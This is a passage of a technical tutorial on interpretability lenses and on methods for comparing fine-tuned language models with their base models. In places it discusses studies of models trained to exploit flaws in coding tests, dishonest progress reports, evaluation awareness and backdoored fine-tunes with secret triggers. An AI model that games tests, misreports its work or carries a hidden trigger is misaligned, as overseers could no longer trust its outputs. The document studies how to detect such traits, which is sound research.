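The difference between 0.717 and 0.531 comes entirely from the choice of words, since the model, the lens and the layers were the same. The 0.717 is probably too high, because it is the best of 22 readouts at the best of 11 positions. Halfway through the reasoning, the long lists scored between 0.47 and 0.54 on all four sets.

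As a control for the probes, Donnelly and colleagues also scored 12 neutral directions at the same position. The 95th percentile of those scores had a median of 0.692 across the four sets, higher than the best probe's 0.661. That control doesn't apply directly to the word lists, but it shows that a score unrelated to testing can look fairly good on this data.

Some high scores have a trivial explanation. At the first token of the user's message, the long lists had an AUC of 0.975 on BBH but 0.242 on WildChat. Every BBH prompt began with "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted the sign with an AUC of 0.973. The readout was probably detecting which of the two words began the prompt.

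The short list may have failed partly because its words describe the wrong kind of awareness. The sign tended to appear on prompts where the original model's output had described the question as looking like a test item. It was slightly less common where that output had expressed suspicion about the user's intentions. "Fictional" and "simulation" fit a staged scenario better than an exam question, so the low score doesn't show that those words would fail to detect suspicion of a staged scenario. The score also covers only one model with an artificial habit.

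### Small probabilities in long replies

A probability that is negligible at one position can matter over a whole reply. If a token has a probability of 0.001 at each of 500 positions, and the positions are independent, the chance that it appears at least once is

$$1-(1-0.001)^{500}\approx 0.39.$$

An analyst who read a single position would see a probability of 0.1% for something that happens in 39% of replies.

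The positions aren't independent, though, because each token depends on the ones before it. A model that has used a word once may be more likely to use it again. The probability also varies between prompts. Suppose it is 0.01 at every position for one prompt in ten and zero for the rest. The average is still 0.001, but the token appears in only 9.9% of replies.

We can find limits on the share of replies that contain the token without assuming independence. The expected number of appearances per reply is still $500\times0.001=0.5$. If the token never appears more than once in a reply, it appears in 50% of replies. If every reply that contains the token has it at all 500 positions, it appears in only 0.1% of replies. The 39% calculated by assuming independence lies between these limits, and we can't determine where in this range a particular model falls from an average probability alone.

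Donnelly and colleagues' results show how strongly behaviour can depend on the prompt. They generated eight replies to each of 200 BBH prompts, and the sign appeared in 63.2% of replies on average. If every prompt had the same 63.2% chance, the rate would vary between the eight runs with a standard deviation of about 3.4 percentage points. The actual standard deviation was 1.1. For $N$ prompts with probabilities $p_i$, the expected variance is

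$$\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i(1-p_i),$$

so the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$ was only about a tenth of what equal probabilities would give. Most prompts must have produced the sign nearly always or nearly never. Eight runs give only a rough estimate, and the same calculation shows much weaker clustering on EvalAwareBench.

Expected counts also matter for a model with many users. A token with a probability of one in ten million at each position will almost never appear at a given position. But a million replies of 500 tokens contain 500 million positions, so we should expect the token to appear about 50 times, whether or not the positions are independent.

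### Sampled answers, and the case for token probability

The most direct way to measure behaviour is to generate replies and grade them. This method handles different wordings, long answers and written reasoning, and needs no target token. Its main drawback is that it needs many replies. If none of 300 independent replies shows a behaviour, its true rate could still be as high as about 1% (the upper limit of a 95% interval). Detecting a rise from 1% to 3% with 80% probability takes roughly 760 replies from each model.

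Graders also make mistakes, which matter most when the behaviour is rare. If a behaviour occurs in 0.5% of replies, a grader that catches every case but wrongly flags 1% of the other replies will produce about two false alarms for each real case. It is therefore worth having people check a sample of the flagged replies as well as a random sample.

Measuring a token's probability takes much less compute than sampling replies, because it needs only one run of the model per prompt. The probability also has no sampling error, changes smoothly, and can move before sampled behaviour does. Suppose the log-odds of a target token rise from −7 to −4 during fine-tuning, which raises its probability from 0.0009 to 0.018. Greedy decoding gives the same reply as before as long as another token is more probable. Even with 20 sampled replies, there is a 70% chance that none starts with the target token.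 The readout shows the change immediately. The behaviour may not change, however, and some fine-tuned models have altered readouts but give the same ordinary answers as before.

Decent evidence suggests that token probabilities track ability when the model is ready to answer. *First Token Probability Guided RAG for Telecom Question Answering* (2025) found that answers with a higher first-token probability were more often correct. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the log-probability of the correct answer followed training compute more closely than any measure derived from that log-probability. Log-probability may therefore be better than accuracy for tracking gradual change.

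The failures in the forecasting study were also easy to detect. The same run of the model gives the most likely token and the option mass, and generating a few dozen replies would have shown that the model was answering a different question.

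## Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base

Suppose a target token has log-odds of −4.0 at layer 20 of a base model and −2.5 at layer 20 of its fine-tuned version. Fine-tuning may have moved the residual stream towards the target, which is usually the change the analyst is looking for. It may also have changed the steps that turn the stream into scores, or shifted the model's predictions in a general way that has little to do with this token.

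### Differences without a change in content

Training can alter the unembedding or the learned factors of the final normalisation, so that the same vector gives different logits. In the toy model from the first section, the normalised vector at layer 2 is (1, 1) and "Paris" has a probability of 0.276. If training changes the row for "Paris" from (−1, 4.5) to (−1, 5), the probability rises to 0.386 even though the vector is the same. Where the embedding and unembedding are one matrix, as in GPT-2, training the embeddings also changes the readout. The analyst can check for such changes by comparing the two models' output weights. If they differ, the analyst can measure the effect by putting the base model's vectors through both output heads and comparing the results.

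Many LoRA fine-tunes correct only matrices inside the layers and leave the output head alone. That removes this problem, but not the others.

The fine-tuned model may also represent the same information along different directions, with later layers changed to match. A uniform change in the length of the stream vectors affects only the tuned lens of the three, because it adds its constant before normalising. If every vector doubles in length, the constant's relative contribution halves. A rotation, or a rescaling of only some coordinates, can affect all three lenses.

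To test for a rotation, an analyst can run both models on ordinary text unrelated to the fine-tuning data, find the rotation that best maps the fine-tuned model's vectors onto the base model's, and apply that rotation to the fine-tuned model's vectors on the prompts of interest. If the shift in the target disappears, a change of coordinates probably explains it. An unrestricted matrix would fit better than a rotation, but it could also remove a real difference.

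Fine-tuning can make a model more or less confident about everything. Suppose it multiplies every logit by 1.5, which changes the probabilities but not the ranking. To check for this, we can plot the fine-tuned model's logit differences on unrelated prompts against the base model's. With this scaling, the points would lie on a line through the origin with a slope of 1.5. Now suppose the difference on the prompt of interest went from −4.0 to −2.5. Scaling alone would have moved it to −6.0, so the change specific to that prompt is 3.5, compared with the 1.5 given by simple subtraction.

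In an appendix, Chlenski and colleagues plot the log-odds of "true" against "false" for 100 yes-or-no questions in Qwen 2.5 models of several sizes. In the instruction-tuned versions, the gap in log-odds between questions with true answers and questions with false ones widened with model size. In the base versions, the median log-odds stayed near zero at every size. The prompts use a chat format and include an instruction to respond only with "true" or "false", which a base model is less likely to follow, so the base models may still have encoded many of the answers.

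The prompt format can also create differences. A chat template wraps the user's message in markers that show who is speaking. If the fine-tuned model gets the template and the base model gets plain text, their prompts differ, and even the last token may not be the same. Chlenski and colleagues found that the logit lens gave substantial log-odds for "true" against "false" before the first layer. The size and sign of these values depended on the embedding of the marker that introduces the assistant's reply, so they did not reflect the question. The remedy is to run both models in both formats and compare them within each format.

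Finally, fine-tuning can move a computation to an earlier or later layer. In this invented example, the fine-tuned model performs the same computation one layer earlier than the base.

| Layer | 18 | 19 | 20 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds, base model | −6 | −5 | −4 | −3 | −2 |
| Log-odds, fine-tuned model | −5 | −4 | −3 | −2 | −2 |

An analyst who reads only layer 20 finds a rise of 1, but both models end at −2. So it's worth comparing the whole trajectories and checking whether one matches the other when shifted by a layer or two.

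### Which model's lens to use

If fine-tuning leaves the output head unchanged, the logit lens is the same for both models, so it doesn't matter which model's lens is used. The tuned lens and the J-lens also depend on the layers above the one being read, so they will generally differ between the two models if fine-tuning changes those layers. The analyst then has three options.

| Lens | What stays fixed | What the comparison can hide |
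|---|---|---|
| The base model's lens for both | The translation from vectors to tokens | New uses that the fine-tuned model's later layers make of a vector |
| Each model's own lens | The fitting procedure | Whether the vectors or the lens changed |
| One lens fitted on both models | The translation, as a compromise between the two | Cases where the same vector leads to different outputs in the two models |

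Using the base model's lens for both models ensures that any difference in the readout comes from the vectors. But if fine-tuning has rotated the vectors, the base lens may produce nonsense for the fine-tuned model, which can look like a large change.

Reading each model with its own lens avoids that problem but introduces another, at least with the tuned lens. As we saw with early guesses, a tuned lens outputs the model's average prediction when it can't extract useful information from a vector. If fine-tuning makes the target common in the model's output on the text used to fit the lens, the new lens will favour the target even at layer 1. The rise at layer 1 is then not evidence of what the model computes there.

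A joint lens averages such differences away. Suppose a direction at layer 20 raises the target's logit by 2 in the fine-tuned model and by 0 in the base model. A J-lens averaged equally over the two models would give that direction an effect of 1 in both.

### Testing a base model's lens on a fine-tuned model

Belrose and colleagues tested whether a tuned lens trained for LLaMA 13B still works on Vicuna 13B. They combined the LLaMA lens's translators with Vicuna's own unembedding, and trained another lens for Vicuna itself as a comparison. They trained both lenses on a sample of RedPajama, an open reproduction of LLaMA's training data. They then measured how far each lens's predictions were from Vicuna's final output, on more RedPajama text and on conversations from Anthropic's Helpful Harmless dataset.

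Belrose and colleagues found no significant difference between the two lenses on the conversations. On RedPajama, the transferred lens was worse by at most 0.3 bits per byte. Transferred lenses also did much better than the logit lens. They conclude that fine-tuning hardly affects the representations that the tuned lens uses, and that people may not need to train a new lens for every fine-tuned model.

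The result suggests that fine-tuning did not rotate Vicuna's vectors substantially, because LLaMA's translators would have failed if it had. An analyst can run the same test on any fine-tuned model, and a small loss on unrelated text is a good sign that the base lens still fits.

The test is less reassuring about small shifts in a single token. In the worst case, the 0.3 bits per byte is 1.2 bits per token if a token averages four bytes, which is equivalent to lowering the typical predicted token's probability by a further factor of 2.3. An average over the whole vocabulary can also hide an error in one token. Suppose the model's final output gives the target log-odds of −4.0 and the lens gives −3.2, with all the other tokens in the right proportions. The KL divergence is only about 0.01 bits, so a lens can pass the test easily and still be off by 0.8 in log-odds on the token the analyst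 cares about. The test also covers only one pair of models, from 2023.

### Separating the vectors from the lens

We can read both models' vectors through both lenses instead of choosing one. For the example at the start of this section, the four readings might be as follows.

| Log-odds of the target | Base lens | Fine-tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| Base vectors | −4.0 | −3.3 |
| Fine-tuned vectors | −3.2 | −2.5 |

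Changing the vectors adds 0.8 with either lens, and changing the lens adds 0.7 with either set of vectors, for a total change of 1.5. An analyst who attributed the whole increase, from −4.0 to −2.5, to the vectors would overstate their effect almost twofold.

The meaning of the 0.7 depends on the lens. With the J-lens, it suggests a real effect of fine-tuning: the fine-tuned model's later layers promote the target more strongly when given the same vector. With the tuned lens, it could be the general preference described above. To check, we can read vectors from unrelated prompts through both lenses. If the target rises by 0.7 there too, the change isn't specific to the prompts of interest. The lens also has a noise floor, which we can estimate by refitting the base model's lens on different text.

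With the logit lens and an unchanged output head, the two columns of the table are identical, and the lens contributes exactly zero. This lens doesn't use the later layers, so those layers may still have changed.

The parts add up so neatly here because there is no interaction. Writing $g$ for the log-odds, with the source of the vectors first and the source of the lens second, the interaction is

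$$I = g(\text{ft},\text{ft}) - g(\text{ft},\text{base}) - g(\text{base},\text{ft}) + g(\text{base},\text{base}).$$

In the table, the interaction is −2.5 + 3.2 + 3.3 − 4.0 = 0. If the bottom-right value were −1.5 instead, the interaction would be 1.0. The vectors would then add 0.8 with the base lens and 1.8 with the fine-tuned lens, and neither number would be the single correct answer. Fine-tuning may have changed an early layer to write something new and a later layer to turn it into the target, so that the full effect appears only with both changes in place. In that case, it's better to report all four values than to split the change in two.

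A large interaction can also come from a rotation. Suppose fine-tuning rotates the toy model's final vector from (0.2, 1.4) to (1.4, −0.2), and the fine-tuned lens rotates it back before the unembedding. The log-odds of "Paris" are then as follows.

| Log-odds of "Paris" | Base lens | Fine-tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| Base vectors | 2.01 | 1.74 |
| Fine-tuned vectors | −6.66 | 2.01 |

Each model read with its own lens gives 2.01, so nothing of interest has changed. Using the base lens on both models would show a drop of 8.7. The interaction is about 9, a sign that the base lens doesn't fit the fine-tuned model's vectors.

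### A post-trained model and its base

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues compared a production model with the base model from which Anthropic had developed it through post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They say they applied the J-lens "identically to both", which could mean that they used one shared set of matrices or that they followed the same procedure for each model. Elsewhere they describe the matrix as something to compute once per model, which suggests that each model had its own. If so, part of any difference between the readouts could come from the lens.

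In one example, a user says they have taken a dose of Tylenol and that "all my pain is gone". Gurnee and colleagues read the vector at "is", before the user has asked for anything. For a standard dose of 1,000 mg, the post-trained model's top tokens included "safely" and "safe". For 8,000 mg, a dangerous overdose, they included "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". The base model gave "pain", "now" and "feels" for both doses.

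Comparing two doses makes this more convincing than a single prompt would. If the lens were always biased toward words about danger, it would show them for both doses, but in the post-trained model they appeared for only one.

Gurnee and colleagues wrote nine prompts in which a user mentions a recent death while asking about something practical, such as how to preserve a relative's letters. They tracked the ranks of "sorry", "loss", "grief" and "sympathy". These words reached the top of the readout in both the base and post-trained models during the reply, so the lens could detect them in the base model too. The words ranked higher in the post-trained model while the models were still processing the user's message. The base model wrote similar replies but tended to represent the sympathy only once its reply had begun.

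In the best-controlled comparison, the models were instructed not to think about a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while copying an unrelated sentence. Both models copied the sentence perfectly, so their outputs were identical. The forbidden concept reached the top five tokens of the readout in nearly every trial for both models. The post-trained model's readout also contained words that began with "fail" in 93% of trials and "damn" in 82%, compared with 17% and 30% for the base model. These words never appeared in either model's readout when the instruction was to think about the concept.

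Post-training probably did change something here, because a lens that worked poorly on the base model would be unlikely to show the forbidden concept so reliably and miss only the words about failure. It is less clear whether those words are a response to a failure, and Gurnee and colleagues are tentative about it. The words might simply be a response to the instruction not to think about something.

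Other differences appeared when the post-trained model was acting out of character. "Disclaimer" and "fictional" often ranked highly at the start of its replies when it played one of 40 characters, but not when the prompt identified it as Claude. They never ranked highly in the base model on the same transcripts. In another test, the researchers started the model's reply with the option it had previously rejected. "BUT" then appeared strongly in the readout, yet the model went on to argue for that option in 88% of cases, so "BUT" was a poor predictor of what the model would write.

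The same study used the J-lens on narrower fine-tunes. One model had learned to exploit flaws in coding tests over several stages of training, and the researchers had a copy from each stage. They counted words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" among the lens's top ten tokens at the start of replies to 40 ordinary coding prompts. A baseline model showed almost none. The count was substantial after the first stage, which trained the model on invented documents about such exploits. It rose further when the model practised coding and fell partway after safety training.

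The documents alone produced much of the effect, so some of it may reflect their subject matter rather than an intention to deceive. A model trained on similar documents that condemn the exploits would be a useful comparison.

An experiment on Claude Haiku 4.5 gives better evidence that a difference in the readout matters. Gurnee and colleagues fine-tuned the model to write short ethical reflections when interrupted partway through a task, then tested it without interruptions. In one test, they gave it transcripts in which an agent had invented a software bug, then asked it for a progress report. Fine-tuning reduced the average dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. It also made words such as "ethical" and "honestly" more prominent in the J-lens before the model wrote anything.

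They removed the directions for 176 such words from both versions. The fine-tuned model's score went back up to 0.22, while the original model's stayed at 0.25. So the directions the lens had identified accounted for most of the improvement.

On a second test, about deceptive role-play, the same ablation with 63 words raised the fine-tuned model's score from 0.05 to 0.23, but it also raised the original model's score from 0.38 to 0.48. If the two effects add, only 0.08 of the 0.18 rise is specific to the fine-tuned model, so testing that model alone would have made the result look much stronger than it is.

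### Agreement between models at different depths

It would help to know how similar two models' readouts are when neither is a fine-tuned version of the other. Chlenski and colleagues measured this in their comparison of open and closed models. They gave 500 yes-or-no questions to five instruction-tuned models, four Qwen and one Llama, and used the logit lens to follow the log-odds of "true" against "false" through the layers.

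They measured agreement between two models as the squared correlation of their values across prompts. It is 1 if one model's values are an exact linear function of the other's, and 0 if they have no linear relation. They calculated it for the log-odds and for the change in log-odds after deleting one sentence of the prompt. The second correlation shows whether the models rely on the same sentences.

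Both kinds of agreement started low and rose about halfway through the layers. For the deletions, agreement stayed at or below about 0.08 through the first 55% of the depth, rose sharply until about 70%, and ended at about 0.40. By contrast, deleting a sentence moved the two models' vectors by similar amounts from early on, with an agreement of roughly 0.65 to 0.85 at most depths. The same sentences therefore tended to disturb the stream in both models, but the models were much less similar in whether those sentences favoured "true" or "false".

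As a control, the researchers replaced "true" and "false" with random pairs of words, such as "fun" and "new", and agreement fell with depth. In a second control, they used random directions instead of token directions for the deletions, and agreement rose in the late layers, ending at about 0.11. So roughly a quarter of the final 0.40 is a general similarity between late layers, unrelated to the answer. Using a tuned lens instead of the logit lens on 100 prompts had little effect on the results.

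At the final layer, the median agreement across 11 open and closed models was 0.72 for the log-odds and 0.45 for the deletions. When the researchers separated questions with true answers from those with false answers, agreement on the log-odds fell to 0.50 for the first group and 0.41 for the second. Much of the 0.72 came from the models giving the same answers, not from any finer similarity.

None of these pairs is a base model and its fine-tuned version. A fine-tuned model starts with its base's weights, so their readouts should agree much more than those of these pairs. We therefore can't use the halfway point as a standard for when to expect agreement. An analyst can still use the method by calculating the agreement at each layer on unrelated prompts, and giving little weight to a difference in the target at layers where agreement is low.

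High agreement doesn't mean the readouts are equal. Chlenski and colleagues derive their measure from the case where a matrix $A$ maps one model's final normalised vector $z_1$ to the other's, $z_2$. If $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the two models' answer directions, and $A^{\top}v_2 = c\,v_1$ for some number $c$, then

$$z_2\cdot v_2 = (Az_1)\cdot v_2 = z_1\cdot(A^{\top}v_2) = c\,(z_1\cdot v_1).$$

The second model's log-odds are $c$ times the first's on every prompt, so the squared correlation is 1 for any nonzero $c$. Adding a constant wouldn't change it either, so this measure would show perfect agreement even if fine-tuning raised the target's log-odds by 3 on every prompt.

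The scale of the log-odds varies between models. On the same questions, the log-odds of GPT-4.1 went beyond ±30, while those of an 8-billion-parameter Llama stayed within ±10. Adding up the probabilities of several spellings of "true" also changes the scale. The study does this in its main results but not in its layer-by-layer results. A threshold such as "a shift of 1 in log-odds" therefore needs calibrating separately for each model and scoring method.

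### TuCo: measuring the effect of fine-tuning without a lens

The measures so far require a lens, and most also require a target token. In *TuCo*, Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025) propose a measure that needs neither. Their starting point is that fine-tuning can change the intermediate vectors a great deal without changing the next-token prediction.

They run the fine-tuned model, and at each layer they also give its current vector to the same layer of the base model. Let $P_\ell$ be the base layer's output, and let $D_\ell$ be the fine-tuned layer's output minus $P_\ell$. The fine-tuned model's stream then follows

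$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + P_\ell + D_\ell.$$

This is exact for any fine-tuned transformer with the usual additive layers, because $P_\ell$ cancels out. The tuning contribution, or TuCo, adds up each part over all the layers at the last position and compares their sizes:

$$\mathrm{TuCo} = \frac{\big\|\sum_\ell D_\ell\big\|_1}{\big\|\sum_\ell P_\ell\big\|_1 + \big\|\sum_\ell D_\ell\big\|_1}.$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. If the base parts add up to (6, 2) and the fine-tuning parts to (1, −1), TuCo is 2/(8 + 2) = 0.2.

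TuCo differs from a comparison of the two models' final vectors. If both models start from the same embeddings, that difference is

$$h_L^{\text{ft}} - h_L^{\text{base}} = \sum_\ell D_\ell + \sum_\ell\big(P_\ell - P_\ell^{\text{base}}\big),$$

where $P_\ell^{\text{base}}$ is the output of layer $\ell$ in the base model's own run. The last sum is the base layers' response to the altered stream. If that response cancels the fine-tuning parts, the final vectors are the same and TuCo is still above zero.

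In one example, Nuti and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B prompts containing a growing number of refusals followed by a harmless question. As the number of refusals increased, the difference between the final vectors at first shrank relative to their size, while TuCo rose.

They also prove a bound on how far apart the final vectors can be. Let $\beta$ be the largest value that the same kind of ratio reaches at any point on the way up, using running sums and all positions in the prompt. Then

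$$\big\|h_L^{\text{ft}} - h_L^{\text{base}}\big\|_1 \le L\,C\,(1+K)^L\,\frac{\beta}{1-\beta},$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $C$ is the largest output that a base layer can produce, and $K$ limits how fast that output can change with the layer's input. If $\beta$ is zero, the final vectors are identical. Otherwise the bound is probably too loose to be useful as an estimate. With 32 layers and $K = 0.5$, for instance, the factor $(1+K)^L$ is about 430,000. A small early change can therefore grow large within the bound, even if fine-tuning adds nothing later.

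The bound applies to $\beta$ but not to TuCo. Suppose fine-tuning makes one layer add (3, 0) and a later layer add (−3, 0). These sum to zero, so TuCo is zero, even though fine-tuning changed the stream between those layers. $\beta$ would detect this change. Because TuCo can miss some of the internal changes that motivated it, the running ratio at each layer is worth recording as well.

To test whether the size of the fine-tuning part affects behaviour, Nuti and colleagues multiplied every $D_\ell$ by a factor between 0.75 and 1.25 while the model ran. A 25% increase raised Llama 2 13B's agreement with statements of Christian belief by 24%. They repeated this with 23 sets of questions about views and personality, choosing the factor on some questions and testing it on others. Depending on the model, the best factor for raising agreement increased it by an average of 1.6% to 5.2%, and the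 best factor for lowering it reduced it by 2.8% to 25.2%. The direction and size of the effect depend on the behaviour.

TuCo separated chats from web text with an AUC of at least 0.89 for eight of nine models and 0.63 for the ninth. We would expect this if fine-tuning mainly affects how models handle conversations. But chats also have a dialogue format that web text lacks, which could account for some of the separation.

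TuCo doesn't require choosing a lens, but some of the other problems in this section still apply. If fine-tuning rotated the stream, the base layers would receive vectors in coordinates they weren't trained on, and TuCo could be large even if the content hadn't changed. A high value also doesn't show what fine-tuning added, which could be a new behaviour, a new tone or a habit of starting with "Sure".

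## Reading the difference between two models directly

Most of the comparisons so far were between separate readouts of the two models. An analyst can instead subtract the base model's vectors from the fine-tuned model's and read the difference. This can reveal what a fine-tune was about even if the analyst has no target token in mind and has never seen the training data.

### The Activation Difference Lens

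Minder, Dumas and colleagues developed one such method, the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. It has four steps:

1. Run the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary web texts, unrelated to the fine-tuning data, through both models.
2. At the middle layer, subtract the base model's vector from the fine-tuned model's at each of the five positions, and average over the texts.
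3. Decode each of the five average differences with the logit lens and with Patchscopes.
4. Add a multiple of each average difference to the fine-tuned model's residual stream while it answers 20 unrelated chat prompts, and see what it writes.

With $N$ for the number of texts, the average difference at position $j$ is

$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(h^{\text{ft}}_{i,j} - h^{\text{base}}_{i,j}\big).$$

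Averaging over many texts reveals changes that fine-tuning makes to the vectors on every text. Suppose fine-tuning shifts the vectors by 0.05 along some direction on all texts, and also causes changes specific to each text, with a standard deviation of 1. The shift is too small to see in a single text. But over 10,000 independent texts, the mean of the specific changes has a standard deviation of 0.01, a fifth of the shift. Averaging also hides changes that occur only on rare inputs. A change of size 1 in one text out of 10,000 adds only 0.0001 to the mean.

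For Patchscopes, the researchers used three prompts made of repeated words, and a language model chose the scale for the inserted vector. When they applied the method to a model trained to be fond of cats, the top token, with 95% of the probability, was an arrow that probably came from the prompt's format. "Cat" ranked fifth, "tiger" ninth and "kitty" tenth. They also asked the same model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist while adding the difference to its residual stream, and it began to write about a "cozy cat coffee".

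### Results on 33 fine-tuned models

Minder and colleagues tested the method on 33 fine-tunes of seven chat models, with between 1 and 32 billion parameters:

- 20 had learned one of five false claims, for example about baking cakes, from invented documents
- six had learned to give harmful advice on medicine, extreme sports or finance, and behaved badly in other areas too
- six had learned a game in which they give hints about a secret word
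- one had picked up its fondness for cats from training on lists of numbers

The first measure was token relevance. A grader model received a description of the fine-tune and the 100 most frequent tokens in the fine-tuning data, excluding common English ones, and judged which of the top 20 tokens in a readout were relevant. At the best of the five positions, between 20% and 80% of the Patchscopes tokens were relevant, depending on the model and the kind of fine-tune. Decoding either model's average vector without the subtraction gave lower percentages. The logit lens did worse than Patchscopes.

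In a more demanding test, the researchers had a GPT-5 agent try to work out the purpose of the fine-tune from these readouts, along with one steered and one ordinary answer to each of the 20 prompts. The agent could also send a limited number of prompts to both models. Agents without ADL saw only ordinary answers and the responses to their own prompts. A grader scored each agent's description from 1 to 5. For the false claims, a score of 2 required naming the topic, and higher scores required specific details.

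| Agent | Models with a score of 2 or more | Models with a score of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| ADL, no prompts of its own | 82% | 24% |
| ADL, up to 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| No ADL, up to 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

The agent with ADL could usually name the topic but gave a detailed account of fewer than a third of the models. The paper puts its advantage on details at more than thirtyfold, but that ratio is unreliable because its denominator is only 1%. The word-game models were an exception, because their responses openly discuss the game and the agents without ADL did well on them. In a statistical model of the scores, fitted to results from two agent models and several graders, access to ADL also had the largest positive effect.

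The trace was still detectable in a harder comparison, where the researchers subtracted the original base model instead of the chat model they had fine-tuned. The difference then also included all the chat training. For the false claims, which they tested on two models, the agent did about as well as before. Chat training on its own left little or no detectable trace, although it changes a model's behaviour far more than training on a few false claims about cakes.

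### Why narrow fine-tuning leaves such a strong trace

If every training document is about cakes, a model can reduce its training loss by representing cakes all the time. Minder and colleagues tested this explanation by undoing the shift while the fine-tuned model ran. At every position they replaced the part of its vector along $\bar\delta$ with the base model's:

$$\tilde h = P\,h^{\text{base}} + (I-P)\,h^{\text{ft}},\qquad P=\frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^{\top}}{\|\bar\delta\|^2}.$$

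For example, if $\bar\delta$ points along the first axis and the vectors are (1, 2) in the base model and (3, 4) in the fine-tuned one, the result is (1, 4).

This replacement made predictions worse on the fine-tuning data in all three models the researchers tested. On ordinary text, it improved predictions in two of the three, so the shift had been making them worse there, as we would expect from overfitting. In the third, Gemma 3 1B, the replacement slightly worsened predictions on ordinary text too, but so did replacements along unrelated directions, which were differences between the base model's vectors at random positions in chat data. The researchers think that this model's vectors had moved so far from the base model's that any replacement would disrupt it.

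They also trained new models on 40,000 documents containing a false claim, mixed with varying amounts of ordinary web text. Adding one ordinary text for every ten documents weakened the trace considerably. With equal numbers of each, no agent averaged a score above 2. A larger share of ordinary text also tended to produce less belief in the false claim, most clearly in the Llama model, so the trace may have weakened partly because the models learned the claim less well.

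Minder and colleagues conclude that narrow fine-tunes may be unrealistic test cases. Researchers often use them as stand-ins for models that have had ordinary post-training, which draws on varied data and has many objectives. A method that works well on a cake model may reveal nothing about a model after ordinary post-training. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible while checking that the model still learns the intended behaviour. I think their caution also applies to noise floors, because a threshold set on a cake model could be much too high for a broader fine-tune.

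### Comparing outputs or weights instead

The subtraction can also use the models' outputs instead of the residual stream. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, Minder and colleagues, 2026) runs both models on the first 30 positions of 1,000 ordinary texts and, at each position, finds the 100 tokens whose logits fine-tuning has raised most. It then ranks every token by how often it appears among those 100. This produces a single list for the whole model without reading intermediate layers or using a lens.

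A comparison of weights needs no text at all. Zhong and Raghunathan's *Watch the Weights* (2026) looks at the matrices through which attention and the MLP write into the residual stream. It subtracts the base model's matrix from the fine-tuned model's and splits the difference by singular value decomposition:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}.$$

If the matrix receives an input $m$ from inside the layer, the fine-tuned model adds

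$$\Delta W\,m = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(v_i\cdot m)\,u_i$$

to the stream beyond what the base model's matrix would add. Each $v_i$ is a pattern in the input, $u_i$ is the direction that the layer writes when the pattern occurs, and $\sigma_i$ is the gain. For a LoRA fine-tune of rank 8, at most eight of the gains are above zero.

Zhong and Ragunathan use the directions $u_i$ to monitor a model's inputs, while Petrowitsch and colleagues decode them into tokens. They have to decode both $u_i$ and $-u_i$, because flipping the signs of $u_i$ and $v_i$ together leaves $\Delta W$ unchanged. An analyst therefore can't tell from the resulting list of tokens whether the fine-tune promotes a word or suppresses it.

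### What changed, but not by how much

Because of the final normalisation, a decoded difference shows the direction of a change but not its size. Petrowitsch and colleagues also rescale every direction to a standard length before decoding.

The toy model from the first section shows how misleading this can be. Its stream at layer 2 is (5, 5), which gives "Paris" a probability of 0.276. Suppose fine-tuning adds one of the following differences.

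| Difference | "Paris" when we read the difference | "Paris" when we read the fine-tuned vector |
|---|---|---|
| (0.001, 0.007) | 0.882 | 0.277 |
| (0.1, 0.7) | 0.882 | 0.344 |
| (1, 7) | 0.882 | 0.678 |

All three differences give the same readout, with a probability of 0.882, but the first has almost no effect on the model. This probability does not measure how likely the model is to write any given word.

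The other parts of ADL discard size too. Steering uses the largest multiple of the difference that still produces coherent text, so if the difference were half as long, the search would choose twice the multiplier. The choice of scale in Patchscopes has the same effect. *Diff Mining* ranks tokens by counts, and doubling every change in the logits would leave the same top 100 tokens at each position.

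Several other quantities do carry size.

| Quantity | What its size describes |
|---|---|
| Length of $\bar\delta_j$ divided by the typical length of the stream at that layer | How far fine-tuning has moved the vectors on ordinary text |
| $\sigma_i\,(v_i\cdot m)$ | How much the changed matrix adds along $u_i$ for a given input |
| Change in a logit difference on the same prompt | How far the balance between two answers has moved |
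| Change in loss when the base model's component replaces the fine-tuned one | How much the model's predictions depend on the shift |

How much a pattern adds depends on its strength as well as the gain $\sigma_i$. A gain of 2 adds only 0.2 if the pattern occurs with strength 0.1, while a gain of 0.5 adds 1.5 if the pattern occurs with strength 3. The loss test uses $\bar\delta$ only as a direction, but it replaces the actual component along that direction, so the loss wouldn't change if the two models' vectors had the same component there.

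It makes sense to report at least one of these quantities next to a list of tokens, along with the same quantity for a repeated fine-tune or a control model.

### Comparing the methods on the same models

Petrowitsch and colleagues compared these methods on fine-tunes of one open model, Qwen3.5-4B. Each fine-tune had a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger, such as a secret string or a certain topic. They decoded everything with the base model's output head, so differences between methods can't come from the choice of head. Where a method needed a fitted lens, they used the base model's.

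One of the models mentioned whales on 94% of prompts that contained a secret string and 0% of prompts without it. The score used the highest-ranked of five target words, "whale", "whales", "ocean", "marine" and "blue". The researchers could choose these words only because they already knew the behaviour, so the score is useful for comparing methods but doesn't simulate a real search.

They summarised the target's rank over layers 8 to 31 in three ways. The best rank is its highest position in any one layer, and the median rank is its middle position across the layers. The overall rank comes from merging the layers into a single list, in which a token with rank $r_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ scores

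$$\rho = \sum_{\ell}\frac{1}{60+r_\ell}.$$

This scoring favors tokens that rank high across many layers. A token that ranks 11th in all 24 layers scores 0.34, while one that ranks first in one layer and 2,000th in the other 23 scores 0.03.

| Method | Best layer | Overall | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation difference, logit lens | 1 | 131 | 2,417 |
| Activation difference, J-lens | 1 | 22 | 169 |
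| Activation difference, J++-lens | 1 | 2 | 46.5 |
| Weight difference, logit lens | 1 | 28 | 48 |
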